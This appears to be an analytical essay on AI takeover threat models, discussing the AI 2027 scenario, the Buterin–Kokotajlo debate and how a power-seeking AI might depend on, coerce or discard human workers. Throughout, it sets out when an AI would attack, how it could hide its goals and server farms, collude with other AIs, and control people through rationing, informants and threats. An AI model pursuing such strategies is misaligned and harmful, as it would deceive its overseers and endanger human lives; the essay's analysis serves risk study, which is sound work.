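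In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In one of the scenario's two endings, Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone in mid-2030 with biological weapons. Drones hunt down survivors such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

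In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts the scenario's pace of progress for the sake of argument, though he expects slower progress. He objects that *AI 2027* has one AI become enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay much the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put air filters and sensors in people's buildings.

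His case for local defence has three preconditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of the leading AI.
- The leading AI cannot immediately hack the defences of every other country or city.
- It does not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin also expects advanced manufacturing to let communities make far more of what they need without global supply chains. In the endurance formula, this would raise *p*, local production, for everyone. He admits he is unusually optimistic about computer security. He thinks software developers with good AI tools will eventually find their own bugs before attackers do, at least in programs where the danger is that an attacker could "gain root access to the thing keeping us alive". Root access means full control of a computer.

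Local defences do not have to work perfectly, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI from trying. Suppose the AI values complete control at 1 and its present position at *v*, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing. Attacking is then better than waiting, on average, only if the chance of success is greater than *v*. If the AI already has 90 per cent of what it wants, defences that cut its chance of success to 85 per cent make waiting the better choice.

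This works only if the AI expects to keep its position. Shulman told Patel that some AIs might attack early because a newer generation was about to replace them, and *v* would then be close to zero. He also thought the threat of mutual destruction might deter AIs less than people, since an AI may not care about losing some copies if others survive.

Kokotajlo (2025) replied to Buterin's post the next day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that the preconditions might prevent a sudden, total victory, but not that they would prevent Consensus-1 from winning a war. Even if France had a power grid and a network that no superintelligence could hack, he argued, "France has to be able to beat Consensus-1's military". He assumed that by this stage the military would be a huge force of robots and drones built in the United States and China, the two largest and most advanced economies.

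Kokotajlo is right that a resilient grid does not defeat an army. Ukraine needed soldiers and foreign weapons as well as repair crews. But a country that loses its grid will struggle to make drones or keep its hospitals open. Secure infrastructure at least forces the AI to use its army, which is slower and easier to notice than a software command.

They disagree mostly about who has powerful AI when the conflict starts. Buterin's argument depends on several groups having comparable systems, with at least one group on the side of the people it protects. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business, and thinks a six-month lead might be decisive. Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post that factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build, so being six months behind might not matter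 much.

Davidson and Lukas Finnveden also disagreed over whether having several independent militaries would help. Finnveden thought the militaries' AIs might all be misaligned and agree to divide the world among themselves. Davidson asked why none of the AIs would make a deal with humans and betray the other AIs. Both possibilities seem realistic. Kokotajlo expected real events to be messier than his scenario, though still grim for humanity.

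### An AI that needs the grid too

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing to a powerful AI could look like everybody on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, answered that in anything like today's world the AI would then stop running too. Its argument assumes that people still operate the economy and that the AI has long-term goals, which give it a reason to keep running.

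Data centres get their electricity from a grid whose power stations need human staff and which has many parts that wear out. According to AI Impacts, a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. Replacements depend on one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with a few crucial companies in different countries. Much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads, and other firms have found it hard to copy.

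The AI might learn to do all of this itself, but it could not be confident of success without practice. People would probably notice an AI practising chip manufacture more easily than one lying about its goals. Shulman similarly told Patel that large server farms are easy to identify and vulnerable early on. He thought this gives an AI a reason to stay hidden while people build the automated industry it needs.

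The formula for endurance time also applies to the AI. If chips last six years and the AI needs only a tenth of them at a time, its stock might last up to 60 years, assuming unused chips don't deteriorate. That might be long enough to learn to make more. Electricity is a much tighter limit. Data centres commonly store enough diesel for a few days at most, and a grid without staff could fail just as quickly.

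An AI could extend this time with its own solar panels and batteries. One reader complained that the AI Impacts post overstates the AI's problems by ignoring such obvious partial solutions. The complaint is fair, but the reader also agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for at least some time. Even a few years of dependence would give people time to respond.

Rationing can answer the objection because it keeps the necessary people alive. The AI would feed grid engineers, chip makers and their families in return for the work that keeps its servers running. This works best if the AI needs few such workers, controls everything they need, and can tell sabotage from an ordinary breakdown.

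Rationing fails if enough of these people refuse together, or if some of them live where the AI does not control the supplies. An AI that rationed bread in Germany could not coerce a chip engineer in Taiwan that way, though it might still be able to buy his chips. AI Impacts notes that it would be much harder to enslave or persuade everyone with the relevant skills than a small, selected group.

The objection also applies to fewer people than it seems to. If the AI needed 100 million workers, each with three dependants, they would total 400 million people, or about 5 per cent of the world's population. The AI might then survive letting the other 95 per cent starve, even though it could not survive killing everyone.

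### If the AI needs human labour

An AI that rules a dependent population gains most from that dependence when workers cannot act together. Each worker then knows that his family will lose its food and heating if he refuses to work, and that the power station will probably run without him. The AI can also reward people who report on their colleagues.

If the workers do act together, they and the AI can each cut off the other's supplies. A typical German city has food for perhaps two or three weeks, counting warehouse stocks, while the AI's data centres have diesel for a few days. A complete strike by grid staff would therefore hurt the AI first. But it would also cut off the strikers' own water and heating, and the AI could threaten them with weapons as well as hunger.

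The Dutch railway strike of 1944 gives some idea of how such a contest might go. The Dutch government in exile called the strike in September to support an Allied offensive, and about 30,000 workers walked out. The German occupiers brought in their own crews to run military trains and blocked food shipments to the western cities for several weeks. The workers stayed out until the liberation the following May. Fighting, a fuel shortage and frozen canals worsened the famine that winter, which killed around 20,000 people.

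Hunger did not break the strike, but the Germans did not need the strikers badly enough to give in. An AI with no crews of its own would be in a weaker position than the Germans. If it had robots that could do even a fifth of the work, it might be able to keep its own servers running and wait out a strike.

Rural people would have some power because the workers would need food, but the AI could rely on a few farming regions and supply them with diesel and fertilizer. At 200 kilograms of grain each per year, 400 million people would eat 80 million tonnes, only about 3 per cent of the world's cereal harvest. Farmers elsewhere therefore could not threaten the AI by withholding their crops.

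Farming districts with a food surplus could still feed strikers and saboteurs, and shelter those who cut power lines at night. The Vietnamese and Afghan precedents are most useful here. The AI would need human crews to repair the lines. The rebels might have no foreign sponsor, but they would not have to capture a capital if they could damage the grid faster than the crews could repair it. But sabotage would also black out hospitals and waterworks, and the AI could blame the rebels and restore power first to towns that reported them.

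The workers' power to strike may not last, because they would lose it if they built robots that could replace them. An AI's promise to feed them for life would be hard to believe if it was about to stop needing them. Workers who understood this would have a strong reason to refuse early, though they might not know what the robots were for.

### If the AI wants people alive but does not need their work

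An AI might keep people alive because it values them, because it promised to, or because doing so takes very few resources. Shulman suggested to Patel that AIs trying to win human cooperation might argue that they were not hostile and could treat people well using few resources. He thought people would struggle to tell whether such a promise was true.

Strikes would no longer give people any power over this AI. Its threats would be weaker too, because starving a city conflicts with wanting its residents alive. If a million people refused to obey, the AI would have to let them go hungry or back down. How far it was willing to go would depend on whether it wanted to keep everyone alive, most people, or only enough for humanity to survive. In the last case, it could starve one city as a warning to other cities.

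Dependence would still give the AI milder ways to apply pressure. It could lower rations without letting anyone starve, or withhold travel, internet access, comfortable heating or the newest medicines. Most people would probably decide that open defiance was not worth the trouble. Many would not want to rebel, and if the AI ran the grid better than the old utility did, they might even come to depend on it more.

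Farmers and off-grid communities could refuse all of this. They could keep growing food and deciding most local matters themselves, and an AI that wanted people alive would have little reason to attack them while they were harmless. Off-grid people would have a better chance of a tolerable life with this kind of AI than with the other two.

They would have much less chance of removing the AI from power. They could interrupt what it needed only by attacking its equipment, and it could watch for preparations and disarm them without killing anyone. Off-grid communities might preserve skills that people would need if the AI failed for some other reason. But unless they could realistically regain influence over the wider world, they would be permanently disempowered under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition.

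### If the AI is indifferent to human survival

An AI that was indifferent to people but still needed workers would have to feed them, so its indifference would become fully dangerous only once it could maintain itself. Shulman described to Patel a "seed" of industrial equipment that could make more parts than it lost to decay and eventually rebuild a whole economy. An AI with this equipment could survive the loss of everything else, but Shulman called the seed a very extreme technological demand because today's chip supply chains are so large.

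Dependence makes most people easy for this AI to get rid of, though it adds no bargaining power, since the AI wants nothing from them. The AI would not need to attack a city. If it took the city's electricity for its own factories, the food, water and heating would fail as a side effect. The reply to Patel is correct here in that city people would die much sooner than farmers. But an AI strong enough to ignore everyone's survival would presumably be strong enough to defeat guerrillas too.

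Self-sufficient farmers would still depend on land, which the AI might also want. Farming occupies nearly half of the world's habitable land. If the AI's factories and solar panels covered 0.1 per cent of that farmland and doubled in area every year, they would cover all of it within ten years. If they doubled only once a decade, this would take about a century, though pollution or a lack of water could drive farmers out sooner.

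Some people would probably survive the collapse of the grid for a while. If only 1 per cent of the world's 3.4 billion rural people did, they would number 34 million, so extinction needs a separate argument. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, the commenter Viliam argued that a superintelligence could ignore people hidden in bunkers, since they could never build technology to match its own, and bomb them if they tried anything. This assumes that it would notice what they were doing. In a world full of cameras and drones it probably would, though people in forests or mountains might escape attention for years if they did very little.

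Scattered survivors could try to sabotage the AI's equipment, but each attack would reveal their location and give it a reason to spend effort on killing them. Those who mainly wanted to live would do better to leave its machines alone and stay away from land it was likely to use. If the Afghan and Vietnamese guerrillas had avoided conflict in this way, the Soviets and the Americans would have had no reason to leave.
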